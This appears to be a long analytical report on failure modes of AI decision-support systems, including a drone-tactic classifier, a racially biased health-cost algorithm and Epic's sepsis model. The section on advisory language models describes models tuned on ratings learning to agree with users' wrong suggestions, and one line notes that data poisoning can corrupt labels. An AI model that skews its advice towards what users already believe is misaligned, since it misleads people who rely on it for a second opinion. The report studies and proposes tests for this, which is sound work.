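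Edwards then trained models to forecast whether the ship would survive a given swarm with each tactic. A crew could compare the two forecasts and choose. Ideally, he would have the crew use closest-first whenever the ship could survive with it, because armed-first leaves the remaining drones for other ships and aircraft to deal with.

His preferred model was a classification tree, which sorts each battle using a series of questions, such as how many bombers of a certain type are in the swarm. He tested it on 69 new battles, retrained it on the results, and tested it on another 69.

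| Test | Tactic | Battles | Predicted a loss, but the ship won | Predicted a win, but the ship lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Closest-first | 35 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Armed-first | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Closest-first | 43 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | Armed-first | 26 | 0 | 4 |

In the first test, the tree correctly predicted the outcome of 27 of 35 closest-first battles and 33 of 34 armed-first ones. All nine errors favoured armed-first. The tree predicted eight too few wins for closest-first, understating its success rate by 23 percentage points, and one too many for armed-first, overstating its success rate by 3. Together, these errors exaggerated the advantage of armed-first by about 26 points. Its real advantage in the 273 training battles was about 23 points, so the error was roughly as large as the advantage itself.

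A crew guided by these forecasts might often have chosen armed-first when closest-first would also have saved the ship and destroyed more drones. The test doesn't show how often, because Edwards simulated each of these battles with only one tactic. The advice would have changed only if the forecast for the other tactic had looked better.

#### Why he chose a model that leans

In the first test, a random forest, which combines many trees, got 61 of 69 forecasts right. The single tree got 60, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, got 57. Edwards still preferred the tree, partly because it wrongly predicted only one win, compared with three for the forest and five for logistic regression. Wrongly predicting a win can lead to the loss of the ship, which is usually worse than the result of wrongly predicting a defeat.

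Whether this preference makes sense depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a wrongly predicted loss does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly predicted win does *c* units. The tree's errors then do 8 + *c* units of harm, and the forest's do 5 + 3*c*. The tree is better if *c* is more than 1.5, which seems likely if a wrongly predicted win could sink the ship. As with the sepsis alarm, though, it would be clearer to keep the forecasts accurate and build the caution into the rule for choosing a tactic. Otherwise, a crew that doesn't know the forecasts are pessimistic might adjust for the same risk again.

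#### How little 69 battles prove

With so few battles, the true accuracy could differ considerably from the measured accuracy. For the closest-first tactic, 27 right out of 35 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 61 to 88 per cent for long-run accuracy. For armed-first, the interval is about 85 to 99 per cent. The intervals overlap slightly, so even the difference between the tactics isn't certain.

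The eight closest-first errors are harder to dismiss as luck because all of them fell on wins. This is partly because there were more wins than losses to get wrong. But if the ship won two-thirds of these battles, as it did in training, and errors were equally likely on wins and losses, all eight would fall on wins only about 4 per cent of the time. This is suggestive evidence that the model is pessimistic.

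The second test then reversed the pattern. The retrained tree again got 60 of 69 forecasts right, but eight of its nine errors were now wrongly predicted wins. Measured by accuracy alone, the model hadn't changed, yet it had gone from too pessimistic to too optimistic. It now overstated the success of closest-first by about 7 points and of armed-first by about 15, so the comparison still favoured armed-first, but by about 8 points instead of 26. (These figures are approximate, since the right and wrong forecasts that Edwards reports for each tactic in this test don't quite add up to the number of battles.)

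Edwards traced some of the new errors to swarms unlike those in the training data. In early trials with only one type of drone, it took 29 missile-carrying drones to sink the ship, and even 300 suicide drones failed. In the second test, a swarm with 23 missile-carrying drones won because many fighters screened them while the ship shot at the closest targets. In another battle, fighters screened suicide drones long enough for them to reach the ship. The tree had learned that the ship could easily defeat such numbers of bombers, so it predicted that the ship would win both battles.

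The underlying problem in these battles was epistemic uncertainty, since simulating more mixed swarms would have supplied the missing knowledge. The crew would have seen an overly optimistic forecast. The errors also affected one particular kind of case, swarms with a screen of fighters, so an evaluator with enough of these battles might find that the model was biased as well. The three modes are therefore different measurements of a model's behaviour, and one gap in the data can affect all of them.

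#### The reported accuracy of 96 per cent

Edwards finally retrained the tree on 420 battles, including those from the earlier tests and more swarms with screening fighters, and reported an accuracy of 96 per cent. He appears to have measured this on the same 420 battles. If so, the figure measures how well the tree fits battles it has already learned from, and the 87 per cent from each of the two earlier tests is a better guide to its accuracy on new ones.

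His labels for the remaining errors are also inconsistent. In the results tables, a "false positive" is a predicted loss that turned out to be a win, but in the summary and conclusion it is a predicted win that turned out to be a loss. By the tables' definition, the final model wrongly predicted nine losses and seven wins. A reader who relied on the summary would think it had wrongly predicted nine wins, which is the dangerous kind of error. The mix-up matters little here because the numbers are close, but in the first test it would have made a cautious model look reckless. Test reports are safer if they describe each error in words, such as "predicted a win, but the ship lost".

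None of the measures Edwards used to choose between models tests calibration. They include overall accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). A crew might treat a 55 per cent chance of survival very differently from a 95 per cent chance, but both count as a predicted win in these results.

### Where a fabricated fact belongs

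Large language models can fail in a way that the 2021 tables don't clearly cover. Suppose a doctor asks one for the maximum dose of a rare drug, and it produces a wrong figure that appears in no reference work. The answer need not be biased or skewed, since it may not affect one group of patients more than another or favour a particular treatment. It isn't uncertain either, because the evidence settles the maximum dose.

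Fabrication seems distinct from hidden epistemic uncertainty, although such uncertainty may cause it. A model that learned little about a drug may fill the gap with a plausible number, but a model can also produce a false statement about a drug that its training data covered thoroughly. Johnson's 2022 list has a general entry for wrong predictions, which would include fabrication but is so broad that it would also include every error produced by a biased or skewed system.

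It seems better to treat a false statement as a separate failure mode, mainly for practical reasons. An investigator needs many cases to establish bias or skew, but can often identify an invented dose from one case by looking it up. The remedies also differ. Rebalancing the training data may reduce a bias, while a hospital can guard against invented doses by having a pharmacist or a separate program check each one against a reference.

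Researchers in other fields also distinguish between these problems. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) list reasons for scepticism about AI models, with separate entries for hallucination (the usual name for fabrication), embedded social biases and overconfidence. They attribute hallucination to the way generative models use probabilities to build their output, which can produce plausible but incorrect information. They say IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments, failed because its recommendations were inaccurate, unsafe and biased.

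A false statement does more damage if nothing warns the user about it. According to Marai and colleagues, a German court in 2026 held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries. Google argued that users knew not to trust such information blindly. The court rejected this defence, finding that readers got no indication that the content was unreliable.

A model could warn users by giving its confidence with each answer. Marai and colleagues doubt that this would be dependable, because they think AI models seldom reliably assess their own uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge. Their article is a viewpoint based on experience and contains no measurements of stated confidence, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in clinical advice or whether newer models do better.

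To measure a model's calibration, testers would give it several hundred clinical questions with known answers, ask for its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and compare those percentages with the share of correct answers. If the model gave 95 per cent confidence on 200 answers about doses and got 160 (80 per cent) right, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. The questions would have to resemble those that doctors ask, because a model might be well calibrated on textbook questions but overconfident about a patient with four diseases.

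Even a perfectly calibrated model would give some wrong advice. If it was right in exactly 95 per cent of those 200 answers, ten of the doses would be wrong but have the same stated confidence as the correct ones. The doctor would know roughly how many errors to expect but would have to check all 200 answers to find them.

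## Which design and data decisions cause faulty recommendations?

Fifteen of the 31 root causes that Nagy and Miller list arise before deployment. The list omits the earlier choice of what the system should predict. The nearest entry is the wrong cost function, but a cost function only measures how far predictions fall from their target, so it can't correct a badly chosen target.

### The choice of target

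Developers often can't observe the thing they want to predict, so they train the model on a proxy, a recorded quantity that usually correlates with it. For example, a hospital looking for the patients who most need care might use spending as a proxy because its records include spending but not need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm built on this proxy. US health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored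 above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider enrolment if they scored above the 55th.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

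The algorithm's cost forecasts were nearly unbiased. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. Because of this gap, accurate cost forecasts understated Black patients' need and led to biased recommendations. Testers could have found the bias only by comparing the scores with a measure of health.

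#### How much a different target would change

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The paper's abstract presents this increase as the effect of remedying the disparity, but the simulation used health data from the year being predicted, which no algorithm would have when the decision is made.

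The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their target, using two-thirds of the data, and tested them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. These figures are the better estimate of what a developer could achieve by changing the target. The change is less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because the group chosen by illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the group chosen by cost.

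Doctors' review did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate that doctors enrolled them, would have given 18.3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but their test shows that the difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

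There were practical reasons to use cost as the target. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarises health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target combining predicted cost with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

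In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) identify the algorithm as Optum's and call it very similar to a US military tool that recommends which service members should get early medical treatment or enter the disability process. The comparison is a warning and doesn't establish that the military tool is biased.

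### The choice of inputs

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that leaving out some inputs can help when a developer has only the proxy to train on. They trained two models to predict future cost, using synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team that approximate the real records. One model used 150 inputs on demographics, current health and past spending, and the other used only the 128 on current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. It also enrolled more Black patients.

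Arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime, illustrate their explanation. Suppose two people have three arrests each, but police make an arrest for 60 per cent of offences in the first person's neighbourhood and 30 per cent in the second's. The first person has probably committed about five offences and the second about ten. If where people live has little effect on how often they offend, the first person is likely to offend less in future. But each offence the first person commits is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to the model can therefore improve its forecasts of arrest and worsen its forecasts of crime.

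Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for models that are linear in the extra input. The input does harm if, among cases otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. It also does harm if it has no relation to the true outcome on average. A developer can measure the input's relation to the proxy but usually has to assume its relation to the true outcome. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to choose its inputs.

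#### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on an incidental cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data. Past spending worked somewhat like this in the cost model, since it reflected access to care as well as illness. The cue can also be unrelated to the patient's body. In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 chest scans from a hospital where 80 per cent of the patients scanned have pneumonia, and 1,000 from another where 10 per cent do. Only the first hospital prints a small mark in the corner of each scan. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the mark is present is right on 800 scans from the first hospital and 900 from the second, so it is 85 per cent accurate without using any information about the lungs.

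Testing on more scans from the same two hospitals would confirm the 85 per cent figure, but scoring each hospital separately would expose the fault, because the model gives every patient in a hospital the same answer. An evaluator could also cover the mark and see whether the answers change. At a third hospital that prints the same mark, the model's advice would be skewed towards pneumonia. The asthma rule that Kroll and Berzins describe may have a similar origin, if asthmatic patients with pneumonia did well because hospitals treated them more intensively.

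#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that won't be available at the time of decision. Antibiotic orders are a risk for a sepsis predictor because doctors often place them once they suspect sepsis. Suppose a tool with access to these orders flags 85 of 100 septic patients in testing, but 55 of the alerts come after the order. Only the other 30 alerts could have given the doctor new information. In use, the failure mode is a missed or late warning, which the tool's overall accuracy hides.

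To find leakage, a tester can check when each input entered the record and count only the alerts that came before the doctor suspected the condition. Obermeyer and colleagues kept inputs and outcomes in separate periods by comparing scores based on one year's claims with health and costs in the next year.

Information from the test data can also leak into training. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists this under inappropriate data splitting, one of its 24 root causes of AI risk. Edwards's final drone model, for example, apparently scored its 96 per cent on battles it had trained on. It also had more training data than the earlier versions, so some of its nine-point lead over them may be real improvement, but his results can't show how much.

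### Why "biased data" is not a diagnosis

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data" covers too many faults to be a useful term. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs. He also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are people's ratings of candidates and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

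They divide the sources of harm into six kinds. The examples below are theirs, while the remedies are illustrations.

| Source of harm | What is wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect a situation that the developer doesn't want to reproduce | Image results for "CEO" when women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies | Decide what the system should show |
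| Representation bias | Some kinds of case have too few examples | About 45 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the US and 1 per cent from China | Collect more of those cases |
| Measurement bias | A label or input is a poor substitute for the real quantity | Prescribed painkillers stand in for pain | Measure something closer to it |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups in which the same inputs mean different things | A disease progresses differently in men and women | Model the groups separately, or add inputs that distinguish them |
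| Evaluation bias | The test cases or the measure of success don't match the intended use | A face benchmark contains few people from some groups | Build a better test |
| Deployment bias | People use the output in ways that the designers did not plan for | A judge interprets a risk score unexpectedly | Change the display, training or procedure |

Collecting more data of the same kind reliably fixes only representation bias. The health-cost algorithm had measurement bias, so doubling the number of Black patients in its training data would not have fixed it. A developer who doesn't know which fault a model has can train it on a quarter, a half and then all of the available cases from the affected group. If the group's error rate keeps falling, more cases should help. If it has levelled off, the labels, the inputs or the form of the model are more likely causes.

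How bias is defined affects whether a search for it finds any. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated applying their method to a tool that warns operators of dangerous faults in power grids. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the tool's only inputs were voltage and current. They noted that the tool might work less well in a different climate, but classified this as data drift. If the tool missed more faults in humid regions, its warnings would still be biased, and the people living there would bear the risk.

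### Collection and recording

Representation bias often starts with how the data are collected. Suresh and Guttag mention data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people, and medical data that exist only for patients considered ill enough to screen. Even a random sample may include too few examples of a small group for the model to learn from, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will make up only about 5 per cent of the sample. The recommendations for that group will be less certain and often biased. A tester should report error rates by group and collect extra test cases for small groups so that their rates are reliable.

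Records can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a risk score that uses family history, which people of different races under-reported to different degrees. Without race as an input, the model underpredicted risk for Black participants. Adding race improved calibration and raised the proportion of the higher-risk half who were Black from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent.

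An adjustment for race can do the opposite. The standard formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment that implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* points out that this could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. The health-cost algorithm ignored race and was still biased. No general rule about including race would have prevented all three problems, so a developer has to find out how each record came to be wrong.

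### Labelling

Wrong labels cause different failures depending on which patients they affect. Suppose clerks labelling the training data miss one in ten sepsis cases at random. A well-fitted model will then estimate 90 per cent of each patient's true risk, so a patient with a 50 per cent risk gets a score of 45. The estimates are too low, but the ranking of patients stays the same. If the clerks make all their mistakes on elderly patients, the model will be biased, with estimates that are too low for the elderly and about right for everyone else.

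The usual test can't find either fault if the test labels come from the same clerks. A hospital would need clinicians to review a random sample of records without seeing the original labels. The sample should include patients labelled as healthy, because the missed cases are among them. If two clinicians review each record independently, how often they disagree also shows how much of the apparent error comes from cases on which experts differ.

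Deliberate poisoning can produce the same wrong labels, but an attacker can choose which cases to spoil.

### Missing rare cases

A model usually gives an answer even when a case is unlike any in its training data, as Edwards's model did for swarms with a screen of fighters. An uncertain recommendation may therefore look like a firm one.

Ordinary testing is bad at detecting errors on rare cases. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random test set of 2,000 patients will contain two such cases on average, and about 14 per cent of the time it will contain none. Even if the model gets all of these cases wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Testers need an additional set of rare cases, chosen by people who know the field, and should report those results separately.

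Banerjee and Chanda (2020), in *AI Failures*, give an example from direct automation. A driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing lorry but did not sound its horn, and the lorry clipped it. The shuttle's designers had apparently provided for stopping but not for warning the other driver. The review draws on press reports of such incidents, so it can illustrate omissions but not show how common they are. Banerjee and Chanda describe a trade-off between spending longer imagining the situations a system might meet and releasing it early to discover them. They want a human supervisor present where mistakes could endanger people.

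Developers can also simulate rare cases. Weapons designers often must, because nobody can collect data from thousands of real battles. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that simulated data must resemble real data in the way the model processes it, which may differ from what people notice. A simulated radar track that looks right to an officer might lack the noise of a real one, and a model could learn to depend on that smoothness. If even a few real examples exist, developers should keep them for testing.

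### The form of the model and its fit

Every learning algorithm limits the patterns that a model can express. For example, septic patients may have a high temperature or an abnormally low one, but a simple logistic regression gives temperature a single weight, so the estimated risk can only rise with temperature or only fall. If most septic patients in the training data have a fever, the model will give low risk scores to patients with a low temperature. This is underfitting, and the resulting failure mode is bias against septic patients with a low temperature. More records won't help, but adding a second input for low temperature or using an algorithm that can fit a curve would.

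Overfitting is the reverse problem. A model with enough parameters can match coincidences in its training data, such as the survival of all four patients with a certain combination of readings. It may then give a fifth patient with those readings a confident estimate that the evidence doesn't support.

Comparing errors on the training data with errors on new data helps distinguish overfitting from underfitting. A model that is wrong on 2 per cent of training cases and 20 per cent of new ones is overfitted. If it is wrong on 19 per cent of training cases and 20 per cent of new ones, it may be underfitted, or the inputs may not contain enough information. Trying a more flexible model on the same data can help show which. If it does no better on new cases, the developer should look for better inputs.

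Developers often treat overfitting with regularisation, which penalises extreme values of the model's parameters during training. Schnitzer and colleagues note that regularisation can lower overall performance, so developers need to repeat earlier tests afterwards. The initial choice of model can't be assessed with a single number, so they propose that the developer write down the reasons for it and a second person check them.

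### The cost function and the alarm threshold

If 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, a tool that never raises an alert is right 98 per cent of the time. A developer who selects models by accuracy may therefore choose one that rarely raises an alert. This happens because accuracy gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms.

Suppose a hospital decides that a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of 20*p*, and raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. An alert is the better choice when

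20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21, which is about 4.8 per cent.

For a patient with a 10 per cent risk of sepsis, not alerting has an expected loss of 2 and alerting has an expected loss of 0.9, so the tool should alert even though the patient probably doesn't have sepsis. The effect across a hospital can be large. In the example below, 50 patients have a 60 per cent risk, 150 have a 10 per cent risk and 800 have a 1 per cent risk.

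| Rule | Alerts | Expected false alarms | Expected missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert above 50% | 50 | 20 | 23 | 480 |
| Alert above 4.8% | 200 | 155 | 8 | 315 |
| Alert for everyone | 1,000 | 947 | 0 | 947 |

The lower threshold cuts the total cost by about a third but quadruples the number of alerts. The calculation assumes that each false alarm costs the same. If nurses start to ignore alerts after the first hundred, the cost of a false alarm is higher than 1, and the threshold should rise. The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. At this threshold, a tool whose estimates are all half the true risk would not issue an alert until the true risk reached 9.5 per cent.

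Developers can build the same preference into training by making each septic patient count 20 times. The best threshold for the score is then 50 per cent, and the decisions are the same in principle. But the score is no longer a probability. The patient with a 10 per cent risk now gets a score of 69 per cent, which could badly mislead a doctor who reads it as the chance of sepsis.

Doing both is a worse mistake. If one engineer weights the training data and another lowers the threshold to 4.8 per cent, the tool will raise an alert for anyone with a true risk above about 0.25 per cent. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer should compare average scores with actual rates of sepsis, then calculate the total cost at several thresholds on new patients.

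### Weak validation

Validation is the last chance to catch these faults before deployment, but it can contain the same mistakes. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health-risk algorithms, including the one in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, by how accurately they predicted cost, the same proxy used in training. A better sample or a stricter pass mark would therefore not have revealed the racial gap in health.

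How developers split the data into training and test sets also matters. Obermeyer's data set contains about two yearly records for each patient. If a developer assigns records at random, many patients will appear in both sets, and a model can score well partly by recognising them. Keeping all of a patient's records in the same set prevents this. To learn whether the tool will work at another hospital, the developer has to leave a whole hospital out of training and test the tool on that hospital's data.

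Evaluators should also decide what counts as a pass before they see the results. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend that data scientists, domain experts and business representatives set these criteria together, because a missed case may matter far more in medicine than in hiring.

### Language models that give advice

Developers commonly tune language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes approval a proxy for correctness, much as cost was a proxy for need. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement. A doctor who writes "I think this is a virus, so antibiotics won't help, right?" may then get a different answer from one who asks neutrally about the same patient. Advice skewed towards what the user already believes is particularly harmful in a tool meant to provide a second opinion.

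A tester can measure how much users' suggestions sway a model by asking each question in three versions, with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one. If the model answers 90 per cent of the neutral questions correctly but only 70 per cent of those with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion has lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Neutral questions alone would not reveal the problem. Nor would a satisfaction survey, in which users might even rate the more agreeable model higher.

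Many advisory systems also retrieve documents and give them to the model with the question. If a hospital's collection holds both the old and the new version of a dosing guideline, the search software may select the old one because its wording is closer to the question. The model can then give the wrong dose even if it summarises the document accurately. Retraining the model would not help, since the fault is in the collection. The hospital could remove superseded documents, show the date of each source beside the answer, and regularly test the system with questions whose answers have recently changed. For each wrong answer, the tester should check which document the software retrieved, because a model can also receive the current guideline and still repeat an outdated dose from its training data.

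## What goes wrong once the system is in use?

A model can pass every test before deployment and still give bad advice in use, because the readings it receives may be wrong or the patients may differ from those in the training data. The system can also fail when its advice is good but nobody acts on it.

### Faulty readings and faulty updates

A learned model applies the same formula to a wrong reading as to a correct one. If a nurse measures a temperature of 39.6°C but types 36.9, the fever disappears from the record, the sepsis score falls and no alert appears. Software can reject an impossible entry, such as 93°C, but it would accept 36.9 because that is a normal temperature. Comparing the entry with the patient's previous reading might reveal the mistake.

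Missing readings also cause trouble, because the software must fill the gap or work without the value. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used sepsis tool from the software company Epic at a Boston hospital group. They treated a blank entry for oxygen supply as room air. This is usually right, but if a nurse has fitted an oxygen mask and not yet recorded it, the patient looks healthier than they are.

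A system may also receive data in a form that its developers didn't plan for. Some laboratories report lactate, which is a warning sign in sepsis when high, in millimoles per litre, and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number nine times as large. If a hospital switches from the first unit to the second, a healthy patient's lactate goes from 1 to 9, and a model built for the old unit will treat it as dangerously high. Staff would probably notice the flood of alerts within hours. A switch in the other direction would make septic patients look healthy, and staff might not notice for weeks that the alerts had stopped.

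Updates can break a system that worked. Epic recommended an alarm threshold of 6 for the first version of its sepsis tool and 25 as a starting point for the second. A hospital that installed the new version but kept the old threshold would get alerts for many patients who score below Epic's suggested starting point. The hospital could catch the problem before any nurse saw it by running last month's records through the new version and counting the alerts.

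### Distribution shift

Even if every reading is correct, the patients may differ from those in the training data. This difference, called distribution shift, has three basic forms. In the table, *x* is a patient's readings and *y* is whether the patient has sepsis.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(*x*) | The risk for given readings, P(*y* given *x*) | The hospital opens a maternity ward | Test the model on the new patients, and add them to the training data if it does badly |
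| The base rate, P(*y*) | The typical readings of septic and other patients, P(*x* given *y*) | The hospital extends a tool from intensive care to general wards | Correct the risk estimates and reconsider the threshold |
| The relation between them, P(*y* given *x*) | Sometimes the inputs | More patients take drugs that suppress fever, so a normal temperature is less reassuring | Retrain the model on recent records |

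Real shifts usually mix these forms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures their combined effect on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more septic patient and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in its training period.

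The COVID-19 pandemic caused a much faster shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's tool in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. If the hospitals had only lost patients who never set off alerts, the share would have risen to just 14 per cent, so the remaining patients must have been sicker, or at least been scored as higher-risk by the model.

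The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said they were getting too many. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

#### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

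Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80 per cent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). The table shows what happens when a hospital uses it on two wards of 1,000 patients each.

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

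The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value. For a base rate *p*, it is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The tool distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well on both wards. But nurses on the second ward find sepsis in only one of every seven patients they check, and might reasonably report that the tool doesn't work.

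The shift also makes the risk estimates too high. If the typical readings of septic and other patients haven't changed, a developer can correct the estimates without retraining the model. The developer converts each estimate to odds and multiplies it by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Here the multiplier is (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18. A patient with an estimated risk of 50 per cent has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.18 and the corrected risk is about 16 per cent.

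### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. Its sepsis model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version, a regularised logistic regression, from about 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the encounters took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

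#### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent test of the model. They applied it to past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7 per cent). At a threshold of 6, their reported figures imply these counts.

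| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

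Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, 183 (7 per cent) had an alert and did not receive antibiotics in time. These are the patients whom the model might have helped, and staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of them. The paper says that the model identified only 7 per cent of patients with sepsis "who were missed by a clinician", which could be misread as 7 per cent of the clinicians' misses.

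#### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before deployment. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also presented the 183 patients as a benefit and said its customers could see the full formula.

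The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67 per cent it already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which compares patients' scores directly. Tuning the weights to Michigan's patients might have raised the AUC, but Epic's statement includes no evidence of how much.

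#### Why the model did worse than expected

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the definition of sepsis that Epic used in training. He says Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. He says Epic's definition isn't the one that matters to patients, but he doesn't say Epic's own analysis was wrong.

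A later Michigan study found signs of leakage in the first version of the sepsis tool, which used antibiotic orders as an input. The study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), covered 77,000 hospitalised adults. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

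Distribution shift is another possible explanation, but it fits the evidence less well than Singh's explanation and leakage do. The training data were several years old and came from other hospitals, and an editorial published with the 2021 study suggested that the model had failed to transfer to Michigan. However, the large drop came from changing the time of measurement at the same hospital, and a model badly matched to Michigan's patients would be unlikely to reach 0.87 on any measure there. If Singh's explanation and leakage account for the drop, the main root causes were design decisions, and they went unnoticed until people outside the company checked the timing.

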